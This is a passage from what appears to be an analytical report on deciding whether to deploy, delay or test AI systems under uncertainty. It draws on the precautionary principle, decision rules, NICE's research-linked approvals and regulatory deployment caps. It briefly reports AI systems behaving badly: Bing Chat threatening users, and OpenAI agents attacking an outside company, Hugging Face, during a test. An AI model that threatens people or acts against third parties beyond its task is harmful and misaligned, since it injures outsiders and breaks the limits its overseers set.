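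Suppose the planner in the running example can say only that the probability of harm lies between 0.05 and 0.5. The average payoff from deploying for one period then lies between 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8 and 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10. Using the midpoint probability, 0.275, gives a payoff of −1, which seems to count against deployment. But if the range ended at 0.4, the midpoint would give +1. The result therefore depends on the exact upper limit, which a planner who cannot defend a single probability can hardly defend either.

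Decision theorists call it deep uncertainty when nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. Weitzman's analysts did not know the chances of extreme warming well, but they still averaged over them. Under deep uncertainty, some people refuse to average at all. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) predicts that the effects of AI will stay uncertain, partly because historical data is lacking. It argues that analysts can reduce the uncertainty by tracing how a hazard might lead to harm and estimating how likely each scenario is. This work need not produce a single figure. If it narrowed the range of probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.2, the planner would deploy, because every probability in that range is below the break-even point of 0.25.

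### Versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when the damage could be serious or irreversible. Applied to AI, the principle would stop a developer from resisting a delay merely because nobody had proved its model dangerous. The developer could still argue that any damage would be repairable, or that the delay would cost too much.

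The mild wording was a compromise. Henry and Henry (2002) report in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* that the United States opposed taking expensive measures without clear evidence that human activity was causing the greenhouse effect. Gollier and Treich (2008), in *Precautionary principle*, take such treaties to mean that the prospect of scientific progress does not justify delaying preventive measures. On that reading, a government cannot answer a serious threat just by promising to fund research. Gollier and Treich also warn that governments can misuse the principle for protectionism.

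The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this need not mean proof of complete safety, only evidence that meets some agreed standard. Having to show that a product is safe also gives a company a reason to study it. If the company may sell the product until somebody else proves harm, it may prefer not to find out whether the product is harmful.

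The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turns precaution into a decision rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor general rule. It prefers an option that yields 7 or 6 to one that yields 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner therefore recommends it only under four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

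- Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen could meet all four conditions, if people can get most of the model's benefits through the developer's servers. Delaying an AI system that might save many lives would fail the second, because people care a great deal about what they would gain. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that the conditions pick out decisions so easy that many other rules would agree with maximin, and therefore give little guidance when one of them fails. *There is no core to precaution* questions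 whether any single decision rule can capture precaution. Gardiner's list is still useful for locating disagreements. For example, two people who both fear an AI catastrophe may differ only about how much the forgone benefits matter.

Steel's own version first requires that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Anyone applying the principle must then specify a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. The precaution must be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle would not also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions. Steel suggests deciding how much safety is wanted, then choosing the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

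### Whether precaution forbids every option

Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle rules out both releasing an AI system and delaying it, because every course of action carries some risk. Steel describes this objection as one half of a dilemma. Critics argue that strong versions of the principle are incoherent, while weak versions are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

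Some supporters reply by limiting the principle to catastrophes. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, for example, sets out eight conditions that define a catastrophe, the knowledge required and the appropriate kinds of precaution. Limiting the principle this way removes the conflict when a delay would sacrifice only convenience or income. Others require the threat to be plausible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that all scholars of the principle seem to agree only on this requirement.

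Neither restriction is enough by itself. As Steel points out, a standard of evidence doesn't help if the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm meets it too. Someone also has to judge whether a threat meets the standard. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for proposals to protect any AI system that has a significant probability of being sentient. People can't confidently apply that rule if they are unsure whether a system meets the threshold.

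Steel's consistency test deals with the conflict more directly. A rule that bans any AI system that could conceivably cause a catastrophe fails the test, because the ban could conceivably cause one too. A better rule would delay a release if there is scientific evidence that it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as tests showing that a model gives novices real help with the difficult steps in making a pathogen. For most products, there is no comparable evidence that a year's delay would be catastrophic, so the rule is consistent. There might be such evidence against delaying a model that finds weaknesses in critical software. The developer could then release the model first to the people who defend that software, which might pass the test when a general delay fails it.

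*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) proves that, even when people cannot compare most of the probabilities, defenders of precaution cannot both allow some trade-offs and always forbid whichever of two options is clearly more likely to end in catastrophe. This challenges some defenders' argument that Sunstein's kind of criticism does not apply under deep uncertainty. For example, a patient might choose between two operations, each of which may cure patients, leave them ill or kill them. One kills somewhat more often but cures far more people. A rule against the option more likely to end in catastrophe would forbid that operation, so anyone who thinks a patient may choose it must reject the rule.

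### Whether ignorance of benefits cancels ignorance of harms

Opponents of precaution sometimes argue that AI may do unexpected good as well as unexpected harm, so the two cancel and only the known effects should count.

Unknown benefits and harms cancel only under particular assumptions. Suppose the known effects of a technology average 2 a year, it also has an unknown effect that is equally likely to be +20 or −20 a year, and the second year's effects are discounted by 10%. If nobody can withdraw the technology or learn anything more, deploying it for two years has an expected value of 3.8, the same as without the unknown effect. But if a year's wait will reveal the unknown effect, the planner can wait and deploy only if it is good, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 22 = 9.9. Waiting is worth more because it avoids all of the possible harm and gives up only one year of the possible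 benefit.

If the planner can withdraw the technology and will learn just as much while using it, deploying now is worth 2 + 9.9 = 11.9. The same ignorance is then a reason to deploy. The choice depends on whether people can respond to a surprise, as it did when they had probabilities.

The equal odds are an assumption too. Someone who has no idea what AI will do cannot know that good surprises are as likely and as large as bad ones.

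### Choosing with a range of probabilities

A planner who cannot settle on one probability can still compare options across the whole range. The table does this for the irreversible technology in the running example, assuming research is certain to expose any harm within a year.

| Option | Expected value if µ = 0.05 | Expected value if µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 15.2 | −19 |
| Wait for the research | 8.55 | 4.5 |
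| Abandon the technology | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary maximin ranks each option only by its worst outcome. Waiting and abandoning tie at 0, because the worst outcome of waiting is that the research exposes harm and the technology stays unused. The research therefore has no value under maximin.

A better worst-case rule, which economists call Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are −19 for deploying now, 4.5 for waiting and 0 for abandoning the technology, so the planner waits. But this rule can turn a delay into something like a ban. If the research finds no harm, the planner still has to consider the highest probability of harm in the range. Starting from 0.5, that probability falls below the break-even point of 0.25 only if the research would have caught at least two-thirds of harms. With weaker research, a planner who follows the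 rule never deploys, so waiting is worth no more than abandoning the technology.

The Hurwicz rule is less pessimistic. It gives weight α to the worst expected value and 1 − α to the best, so deploying now scores −19α + 15.2(1 − α). Without research, the planner should abandon the technology if α is above 0.44. With certain research on the way, the planner should wait if α is above 0.22. The prospect of research halves the α needed to justify holding back today. The rule doesn't determine α, so two planners with the same range can choose different weights.

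Stewart discusses the philosopher Isaac Levi's approach, which uses caution only as a tie-breaker. Levi's rule keeps every option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Deploying now is best if µ is below about 0.15, and waiting is best above that. Abandoning the technology is never best, so the rule excludes it. A second rule, such as choosing the option with the better worst case, can then favour waiting over deploying now.

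Precaution does not always mean choosing the option with the best-known odds. In an example from Henry and Henry, catastrophe has a probability of 1 per cent and a windfall 5 per cent under one scientific theory, and the figures are reversed under another. A risky investment has an average payoff of 4 under the first theory and −4 under the second. A hedged alternative yields −4.5 under both. Henry and Henry call the hedge intuitively precautionary, but the risky investment has the higher average payoff whichever theory is right.

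In their main result, Henry and Henry prove that, for a wide class of preferences, a planner who ignores every option to which science cannot assign definite odds does worse than one who considers all the options. Gollier, Jullien and Treich had interpreted precaution in terms of later research that improves a single estimate of the risk. Henry and Henry interpret it as a response to the uncertainty itself, so it can make sense even when no research is under way.

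### When free information seems unwelcome

A planner who uses the worst-case rule may even want to avoid free information. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of harm is 0.2, so deploying for one period is worth 2. Researchers then offer a free test that measures activity inside the model and gives a high or low reading. Harmful systems always give one reading and harmless systems the other, but nobody knows which reading means harm. The probability q that a high reading means harm could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

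After a high reading, the probability that the system is harmful is

0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q))

This is about 0.03 if q is 0.1 and 0.69 if q is 0.9. A low reading gives the same range. Either way, the average payoff from deploying now is between about −18 and 9, so the planner does not deploy and gets 0. Without the test, the planner would have deployed with an expected payoff of 2, and so would have paid up to 2 to avoid seeing the result.

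Good's theorem does not rule this out, because the planner has no single set of probabilities. The loss comes from reconsidering after the test. Before the test, a policy of deploying regardless of the reading is worth 2 for every value of q. A planner who commits to a policy in advance can always choose to ignore the test, so the test does no harm. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, note that choosing a policy in advance is controversial when nobody has to, since it seems sensible to look at the data first.

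The example gives regulators a reason to agree beforehand on how to weigh a new test's results, but not to refuse the test. Otherwise, a cautious regulator could hold back a system because of a measurement that nobody can yet interpret, without any new evidence that the system is dangerous.

### Harms nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities still requires a list of what might go wrong. Dominitz and Manski add a leftover category for anything the list omits. The planner gives this category a weight between 0 (impossible) and 1, and unlike probabilities, the weights do not have to add up to 1. The planner also sets limits on how much better or worse deployment could be than holding back if something unlisted happens.

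In the running example, deployment is better by 2 than holding back when only the known possibilities are counted. If the leftover category has a weight of 0.1, the choice depends on those limits.

| If something unlisted happens, deployment could be | Weighted effect | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| from 10 better to 15 worse | +1 to −1.5 | Deploy |
| from 50 better to 50 worse | +5 to −5 | No definite answer |
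| from 30 worse to 100 worse | −3 to −10 | Hold back |

In the middle row, there is equal room for good and bad surprises, and the planner is left without an answer. This is further evidence against the claim that ignorance cancels, because cancelling would have restored the planner's original answer.

The last row is the precautionary case. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks underestimates the harm from the less familiar option. Using this argument against an AI system requires showing that holding it back would bring fewer surprises. That seems likely if people have been doing the same work safely for decades, and less likely if the system would protect computer networks against new kinds of attack. The weight of 0.1 is also hard to defend, and Dominitz and Manski admit that a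 decision-maker may struggle to choose a weight.

No research programme targets a harm that nobody has thought of. A study of known dangers has almost no chance of detecting such a harm, so the possibility of unforeseen harm adds little to the case for delaying a release until that study is finished. That possibility is a better argument for limiting the scale of use or keeping the system easy to withdraw, since a quick withdrawal reduces the damage whatever its cause.

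Governments can also prepare for emergencies without predicting them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in a year. The paper recommends building capabilities that would work in many possible futures, as Dutch flood planners do.

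### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had urged him to oppose it, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published an article in favour of evidence-based AI policy. They wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies.

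Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure, and many have received money from companies that regulation would affect. A good record also does not rule out an unprecedented failure. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the disaster of 1986. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

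Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They say ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But it is a reason to introduce process rules at once, because these produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Companies often avoid writing down dangers because a court might later read the documents, so Casper and colleagues want the documentation to be compulsory and open to scrutiny.

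On the other side, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts prediction and modelling as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred. By 2025, supporters of evidence-based policy also acknowledged that industries had used the idea to justify inaction. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more and protect outside researchers. Much of this overlaps with the 15 proposals.

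The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government should need before it restricts deployment. A high standard makes sense for a permanent ban, which is hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights is also hard to undo, so by the same reasoning it should require strong evidence of safety. A temporary delay is a much smaller commitment than either.

Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues consider the paperwork of registering a model negligible compared with the possible harms. Testing can be more demanding, and since August 2025 the European Union has imposed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) examines how to make the required evaluations informative without burdening providers excessively. A rule that requires testing before release governs how a developer proceeds,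 but if the tests take a year, it also delays deployment by a year.

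## How medicine decides between access and research

Health services often have to decide whether to offer a new treatment before anyone knows how well it works. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises treatments for the National Health Service (NHS), which has to fund the drugs that NICE approves. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, set out how NICE should choose among four verdicts:

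- Approve: the NHS offers the treatment, and nobody needs to study it further.
- Approve with research: the NHS offers the treatment while researchers study it.
- Use only in research: only patients in a suitable study can have the treatment.
- Reject: the NHS does not offer the treatment.

These are close to the four choices about AI: deploy, deploy while researching, hold back while researching, and abandon. One difference is that NICE can revise any verdict, so a rejection need not be permanent.

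The NHS has a limited budget, so money spent on one treatment means less care for other patients. NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a treatment gives each patient h extra QALYs at an extra cost of c, and the NHS could gain one QALY elsewhere by spending k. Then

net health effect = h − c/k

The treatment is worthwhile if this is positive. When Claxton and colleagues were writing, NICE used values of k between £20,000 and £30,000.

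### The seven questions

Claxton and colleagues reach a verdict by asking seven questions in order.

1. Does the treatment look worthwhile on average? NICE's appraisals usually stopped here.
2. Would approval commit significant costs that nobody can recover? These include equipment and training. They also include treatments that cost a lot at first and repay it in better health only years later, if patients could have waited for better evidence.
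3. Does more research look worthwhile? The value of perfect information sets an upper limit. Omalizumab, an asthma drug, cost about £94,000 per extra QALY in children aged 6 to 11, and the analysis found no chance that it was worthwhile at that price. Research could not have changed the decision to reject it.
4. Can the research go ahead if NICE approves the treatment? For a treatment that does not look worthwhile, the question is whether the research can go ahead without approval.
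5. Will time settle other uncertainties? A drug's price may fall when its patent expires, for example, or a better drug may replace it.
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs? This depends on whether anyone will actually do the study, when it will report and how much it will reveal.
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs? The costs include any evidence that approval would prevent researchers from collecting, and any spending that nobody can recover.

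NICE doesn't always need all seven answers. If approval would commit no significant irrecoverable costs, the verdicts are as follows.

| Research | Treatment looks worthwhile | Treatment does not look worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Not worth its cost | Approve | Reject |
| Possible with or without approval | Approve with research | Use only in research |
| Possible only without approval | Approve or use only in research, depending on question 7 | Use only in research |
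| Possible only with approval | Approve with research | Approve with research or reject, depending on question 7 |

Irrecoverable costs make the verdicts more cautious, for the same reason that quasi-option value can favour holding back an AI system. NICE might restrict a treatment to research even though the research could continue after approval. It might also reject a treatment that looks worthwhile and needs no further study, if a price change could soon make the spending a mistake.

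### Why a promising treatment may have to wait

Approving a treatment can end research on it. Once the NHS offers it to everyone, doctors may consider it unethical to randomly assign some patients to go without, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial. NICE therefore has to weigh the benefit to today's patients against the value of the evidence to future ones.

The same can happen in the running example. Deploying a technology that the planner can withdraw was worth 9.2 because research continued while people used it. If deployment stops the research, deploying is worth only 3.8, while waiting for certain research is still worth 7.2. The planner should then wait, even though the technology would be easy to withdraw.

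Restricting a treatment to research raises ethical objections because some patients will go without something that is probably better than their current care. Access may also depend on whether a patient lives near a trial. Claxton and colleagues accept that these patients are worse off than if the treatment were approved, but point out that nobody is worse off than if it were rejected. They also argue that the restriction does not coerce patients into joining a trial, as long as those who refuse still receive standard care.

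A treatment that does not look worthwhile can also deserve approval with research if only wide use can supply the evidence. Researchers may need many patients to detect a rare side effect, or years of routine use to find out who benefits most. Approval is justified only if the evidence is worth more than the health lost by using the treatment in the meantime, which Claxton and colleagues expect to be uncommon. Gans's pessimist is in the same position, deploying a reversible technology because only use can reveal the harm.

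Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies with, without, or only in research*, conclude that NICE should approve a treatment outright only if it looks worthwhile, but should not approve every treatment that looks worthwhile or reject every one that doesn't.

### A treatment for angina

Claxton and colleagues applied the questions to enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP), a treatment for chronic angina in which inflatable cuffs squeeze the patient's legs in time with the heartbeat. NICE never ruled on it, so the case is only an illustration. One randomised trial had found that patients' quality of life was better after a year, and five specialists estimated how long the improvement would last.

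EECP cost £4,744 per patient and added about 0.245 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced 0.237 QALYs elsewhere, so the net gain was less than three days of healthy life per patient. EECP had only a 43 per cent chance of being worthwhile, but the average net gain was still positive because the possible gains were larger than the possible losses.

Approval would have committed about £170 million to machines, 19 per cent of the total cost. Each patient's treatment would have taken 14 years on average to produce enough health to justify its cost. Perfect information would have been worth up to 9,287 QALYs, or £186 million, whereas a trial might have cost between £1.5 million and £10 million.

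The table shows how many more QALYs each verdict would produce than rejection if the NHS used EECP for ten years. It excludes the trial's cost, which is small by comparison.

| Verdict | Research reports after 3 years | Research reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Approve with research | 3,982 | 2,434 |
| Use only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |

Using EECP only in research is best in both columns, even if the trial could continue after approval. Angina is a long-term condition, so most patients could still have had the treatment once the results were in. The NHS would also have avoided buying machines that it might later abandon. But a few patients would have died or become too ill to benefit fully during the wait.

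The figures for the research verdicts are probably too high, because they assume that the trial goes ahead and resolves more uncertainty than a real trial would. The result also depends on k. When k is £30,000 per QALY, the chance that EECP is worthwhile rises to 70 per cent, and the value of perfect information falls to 2,774 QALYs.

Waiting was harder to justify for clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients with acute heart problems. A year's treatment looked worthwhile, but this was uncertain, and approval would probably have prevented the trial needed to find out. But these patients could not postpone treatment until the results arrived. Restricting the drug to research would have been better only if the trial reported within three years. Even a one-year trial would not have justified the restriction if it had only a 50 per cent chance of being completed. Claxton and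 colleagues thought approval was the better decision.

### How often NICE has used the research verdicts

Longworth, Youn and colleagues (2013), in *When does NICE recommend the use of health technologies within a programme*, found 29 final guidance documents up to January 2010 that contained a research verdict. Of these, 86 per cent restricted a treatment to research, and NICE did not consider most of those treatments worth their cost. So NICE seldom protected a trial by holding back a treatment that looked worthwhile. Its use of research verdicts was already declining.

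NICE rarely restricted treatments to use in research. The Office of Health Economics (2020), a research organisation, counted 28 such restrictions among the 880 recommendations NICE made between 2000 and 2019, excluding appraisals that ended early. Another 34 recommendations, all for cancer drugs, gave patients access through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which now pays for promising drugs while researchers collect more evidence.

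Pijeira Perez and Hughes (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved By The National Institute For Health And Care Excellence*, counted 54 decisions tied to research in NICE's standard drug appraisals between March 2000 and September 2022. NICE limited the drug to use in research in 13 of them and approved it alongside further research in 41. The count covers only drugs, so it isn't directly comparable with Longworth and colleagues' count, but it suggests that NICE now prefers to give patients access first.

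NICE later received new evidence in nine of the 13 cases where it had withheld general access, but in only seven of the 41 where it had granted general access. Some of the 41 were probably too recent for a review. The research fully met NICE's request in just six of the 16 cases with new evidence, and most of the evidence had possible or serious problems of bias.

One would expect this difference from the incentives. A company needs results before it can sell widely if its drug is restricted to research, but not if the drug is already approved. Claxton and colleagues noted in 2011 that NICE had no credible way to enforce a promise of research. If a company never did the study, the evidence would be the same as when NICE approved the drug, so withdrawing the drug would be unfair to later patients.

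NICE has since developed other ways to give early access. *Approaches used to model patient and carer health-related quality of life* (2026) covers 111 uses of drugs for rare diseases. NICE restricted one of these uses to research, but recommended 13 through the Cancer Drugs Fund or similar agreements.

In 2022, NICE began testing "early value assessments" for devices, software and other products that are not medicines. *Early health technology assessment* (2025) explains that a committee only has to find it plausible that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. The committee can then recommend the product on condition that more evidence is collected, and NICE publishes a plan for collecting it. According to *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making* (2026), NICE has recommended some digital mental health tools for early use on these terms.

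### The questions applied to a medical chatbot

Suppose a national health service is considering a chatbot for its telephone advice line. The chatbot would ask callers about their symptoms and tell them whether to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home, as nurses do now.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Does it look worthwhile? | Yes, because it answers at once and frees nurses for other work |
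| 2. Are there significant irrecoverable costs? | No, as long as the service keeps its nurses |
| 3. Does more research look worthwhile? | Yes, because bad advice could be fatal and real callers may describe symptoms less clearly than test cases do |
| 4. Can the research go ahead with approval? | No, because if every caller gets the chatbot, there is no comparison group |
| 5. Will time settle other uncertainties? | Partly, since the developer will probably replace the model within a year |
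| 6. Are the benefits of research greater than its costs? | Yes, if the trial reports well before the model is replaced |
| 7. Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs? | No, if the delay is short and the trial might prevent serious harm |

The verdict is to use the chatbot only in research. A low price alone would not change this. Claxton and colleagues note that even a free treatment may deserve restriction or rejection if its harms are uncertain enough.

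The trial could randomly assign callers to the chatbot or a nurse. Suppose one call in 2,000 to a nurse ends with a seriously ill person wrongly staying at home, and the service wants to know whether the chatbot makes this mistake twice as often. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 47,000 callers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If 2,000 callers a day took part, it could enrol both groups in seven weeks. With a month to follow up the callers and another to analyse the results, the service would have its answer in less than four months.

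If the main worry were a fatal error that occurs once in a million calls, a trial of this size would almost certainly miss it. The service might then approve the chatbot with research instead, and check the records of everyone who used it. If the service planned to dismiss its nurses at launch, the answer to question 2 would change, and the service would have a stronger reason to finish the trial first.

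### Where the comparison fails

A trial that compares callers who use a chatbot with callers who speak to a nurse can miss harm to other people. If the chatbot sends too many people to hospital, everyone there waits longer, including the callers who spoke to a nurse, so comparing the two groups does not reveal the harm. Medicine has the same problem with antibiotics, since overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. The problem could be worse with AI agents that have access to a company's systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outside company that had not agreed to take part in a test.

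AI products also change faster than most treatments. A drug usually has the same active ingredient ten years after its trial. Claxton and colleagues found that if a new treatment made EECP obsolete after five years, a trial with one year of follow-up would still be worth its cost if its results were available within four years. If a chatbot is in use for only a year, a four-month trial leaves eight months to use the results, unless they also apply to the next model. The developer could leave the chatbot unchanged during the trial, but callers might then miss safety improvements.

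There may be no suitable trial for effects on a whole society. Researchers can randomly assign patients, schools or even towns, but they can't give half the people in a country a national labour market with AI and the other half one without it. If no study can supply the evidence, both research verdicts are ruled out, leaving only approval and rejection. Question 5 then matters most. If approval would be hard to reverse and more evidence is likely to emerge over time, rejecting the technology for now may be better than approving it.

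NICE's verdicts matter because the NHS pays for most treatment in England. Many AI companies offer their products directly to the public, and no body has a similar power to withhold AI systems in general until there is enough evidence. Callers assigned to a nurse could still consult another chatbot, which would make the trial's results harder to interpret. A health service, school system or army can apply the four verdicts to the AI it buys, but restricting a publicly available model to research would require a law or the developer's consent.

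## Rules that tie the pace of deployment to what is learned

A regulator with the power to restrict AI systems can let their use grow as evidence comes in. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a rule of this kind, in which the regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology by each date and adjusts the cap as it learns more.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

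Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms by waiting, while Gans assumes that they learn through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both, and for harms that appear only with both use and time. If an AI tutor weakens pupils' writing over two years, neither a month of use by a million pupils nor ten years without any use will reveal much.

In their model, a company decides how quickly to scale up a technology that nobody can later scale down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company knows at least as much about it as the regulator does, but is biased towards expansion because it bears less of the harm than society does or receives more than its share of the gains.

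The regulator finds the right cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the company itself with only the information it has. The company can stay below the cap without penalty but may never exceed it.

Suppose, in the running example, that nobody can withdraw the technology, that a laboratory finds half of harms within the year, and that use may reveal the rest. A planner would then deploy to 37 per cent of users at first, so the regulator sets the first year's cap at that level. The cap stays there if harm appears. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from 0.2 to about 0.07, and the regulator removes the cap.

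This rule is worth 4.9, mostly because the regulator is willing to move the cap. If the regulator kept the cap at 37 per cent whatever happened, the technology would be worth only 1.4, less than the 3.8 it would be worth with no cap.

### What the two theorems show

Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule robust if it gives society the best possible result in the worst case. The regulator does not know what the company has privately learned or exactly how biased the company is, so it judges each rule by the least favourable combination of the two. Their first theorem is that the moving cap is robust in this sense.

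If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can beat the regulator's own plan, which is worth 4.9 in the example. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap secures at least that value whatever else the company knows. A company biased towards expansion stays below the cap only when it has private reasons for caution, and society then gains from its restraint. Suppose the company can tell for certain whether the technology is harmful, and would lose by launching a harmful one. It then launches only harmless technologies, and the expected value for society rises to 10.2.

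The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it could switch to another rule that is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose a regulator threatens to freeze a company's growth permanently if it ever breaks the cap. Once the company has broken it and no harm has appeared, the regulator would do better to let the company grow, so the company may not believe the threat. The moving cap avoids this problem because at each date it is what the regulator would choose anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other robust rule is time-consistent if the technology can take only a finite number of scales.

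How high the cap should be depends on the probability of harm, the damage and the speed of learning. Neither theorem gives a level, so the regulator still has to estimate all three. The theorems also concern the worst case, so a regulator with good information about a company might do better on average with another rule. And a new government with different aims could abandon a time-consistent rule.

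Other limits come from the model's assumptions. It has only one company, so it leaves out rivals. The regulator can observe the scale of use and enforce the cap perfectly, which would be impossible once a developer had published an AI model's weights. The technology is always irreversible, whereas the planner in the running example should deploy to everybody at once if the technology can be withdrawn. The company never profits from a harmful technology. A company that did would go straight to the cap, and society would gain nothing from what the company knew.

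Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if a delay also gives people time to make the technology safer. A cap could therefore rise either because researchers have built a safeguard or because they have failed to find a harm.

### Testing on a few users first

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company and the regulator start with the same estimate of the danger. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer starts out more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

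Economists often recommend dealing with harm to outsiders through a tax equal to the damage, but such a tax works poorly on an optimistic developer. Suppose the developer in the running example would earn the full benefit of 10 and pay a tax of 40 if the damage occurred. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 0.3, so it expects damage of 12 and wants to stop the launch. The developer puts the probability at 0.05, expects to pay 2, and goes ahead. To deter it, the regulator would need a tax of more than 200. But a tax that high would also deter a developer from launching another product that both it and the regulator considered worth launching because the probability of harm was only 0.1. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes based on expected damage generally fail too.

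They recommend a rule with two stages. First, the regulator either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it either allows a wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this rule achieves the best outcome for society even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. The test requirement resembles NICE's verdict of "use only in research", but the regulator can impose it even when nobody has asked the regulator to buy the product.

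The size of the test matters because a small one may reveal nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning something is

(users in the test / users needed for certainty)^α

where α is below 1, so the first users teach the most. If certainty takes a million users and α is 0.5, a test on 10,000 has a 10 per cent chance of producing information, and one on 250,000 has a 50 per cent chance. Even a successful test leaves some uncertainty, partly because effects in the short run can differ from those in the long run.

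Regulators already use similar rules in finance and transport. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted them. The United States and Germany run comparable programmes for self-driving vehicles.

Guerreiro and colleagues report that people used to find it implausible that an AI company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a limited release of its Claude Mythos model. Companies therefore sometimes test voluntarily, but Guerreiro and colleagues' model implies that companies will not choose the amount of testing best for society, because they do not bear all of the harm.

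The two-stage rule depends heavily on the regulator's judgement. Guerreiro and colleagues treat society's beliefs as the standard and the developer's beliefs as too optimistic. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will require needless tests and withdraw useful systems. For an open-weight model, the test also has to come before the weights are published.

### Preparing now and regulating later

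Many governments lack the staff, information or legal powers to run either rule. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think governments should acquire these first and avoid heavy regulation for now. They start from four assumptions:

- AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it would bring.
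- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such military importance.
- Building the capacity to oversee it takes years.

Winter and Bullock's proposals, like Casper and colleagues' process rules, would mostly give governments information, through company reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They consider the burden tiny. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped would have required each of about five companies to send an email every few months.

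The word "radical" refers to the effort governments should make. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit, since even a 5 per cent chance of improving such a transition would justify the cost. They are much more cautious about rules that slow innovation, because governments have been bad at predicting technology and rules are hard to change once adopted. For example, in 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

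They also want rules that regulators can update. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Most of these measures are worth having under almost any view of AI. A regulator can adjust a cap only on the evidence it has, so Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule would work better with the reporting that Winter and Bullock propose. The problem is the second half of the strategy, in which governments regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed".

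### Whether anyone will recognise the moment

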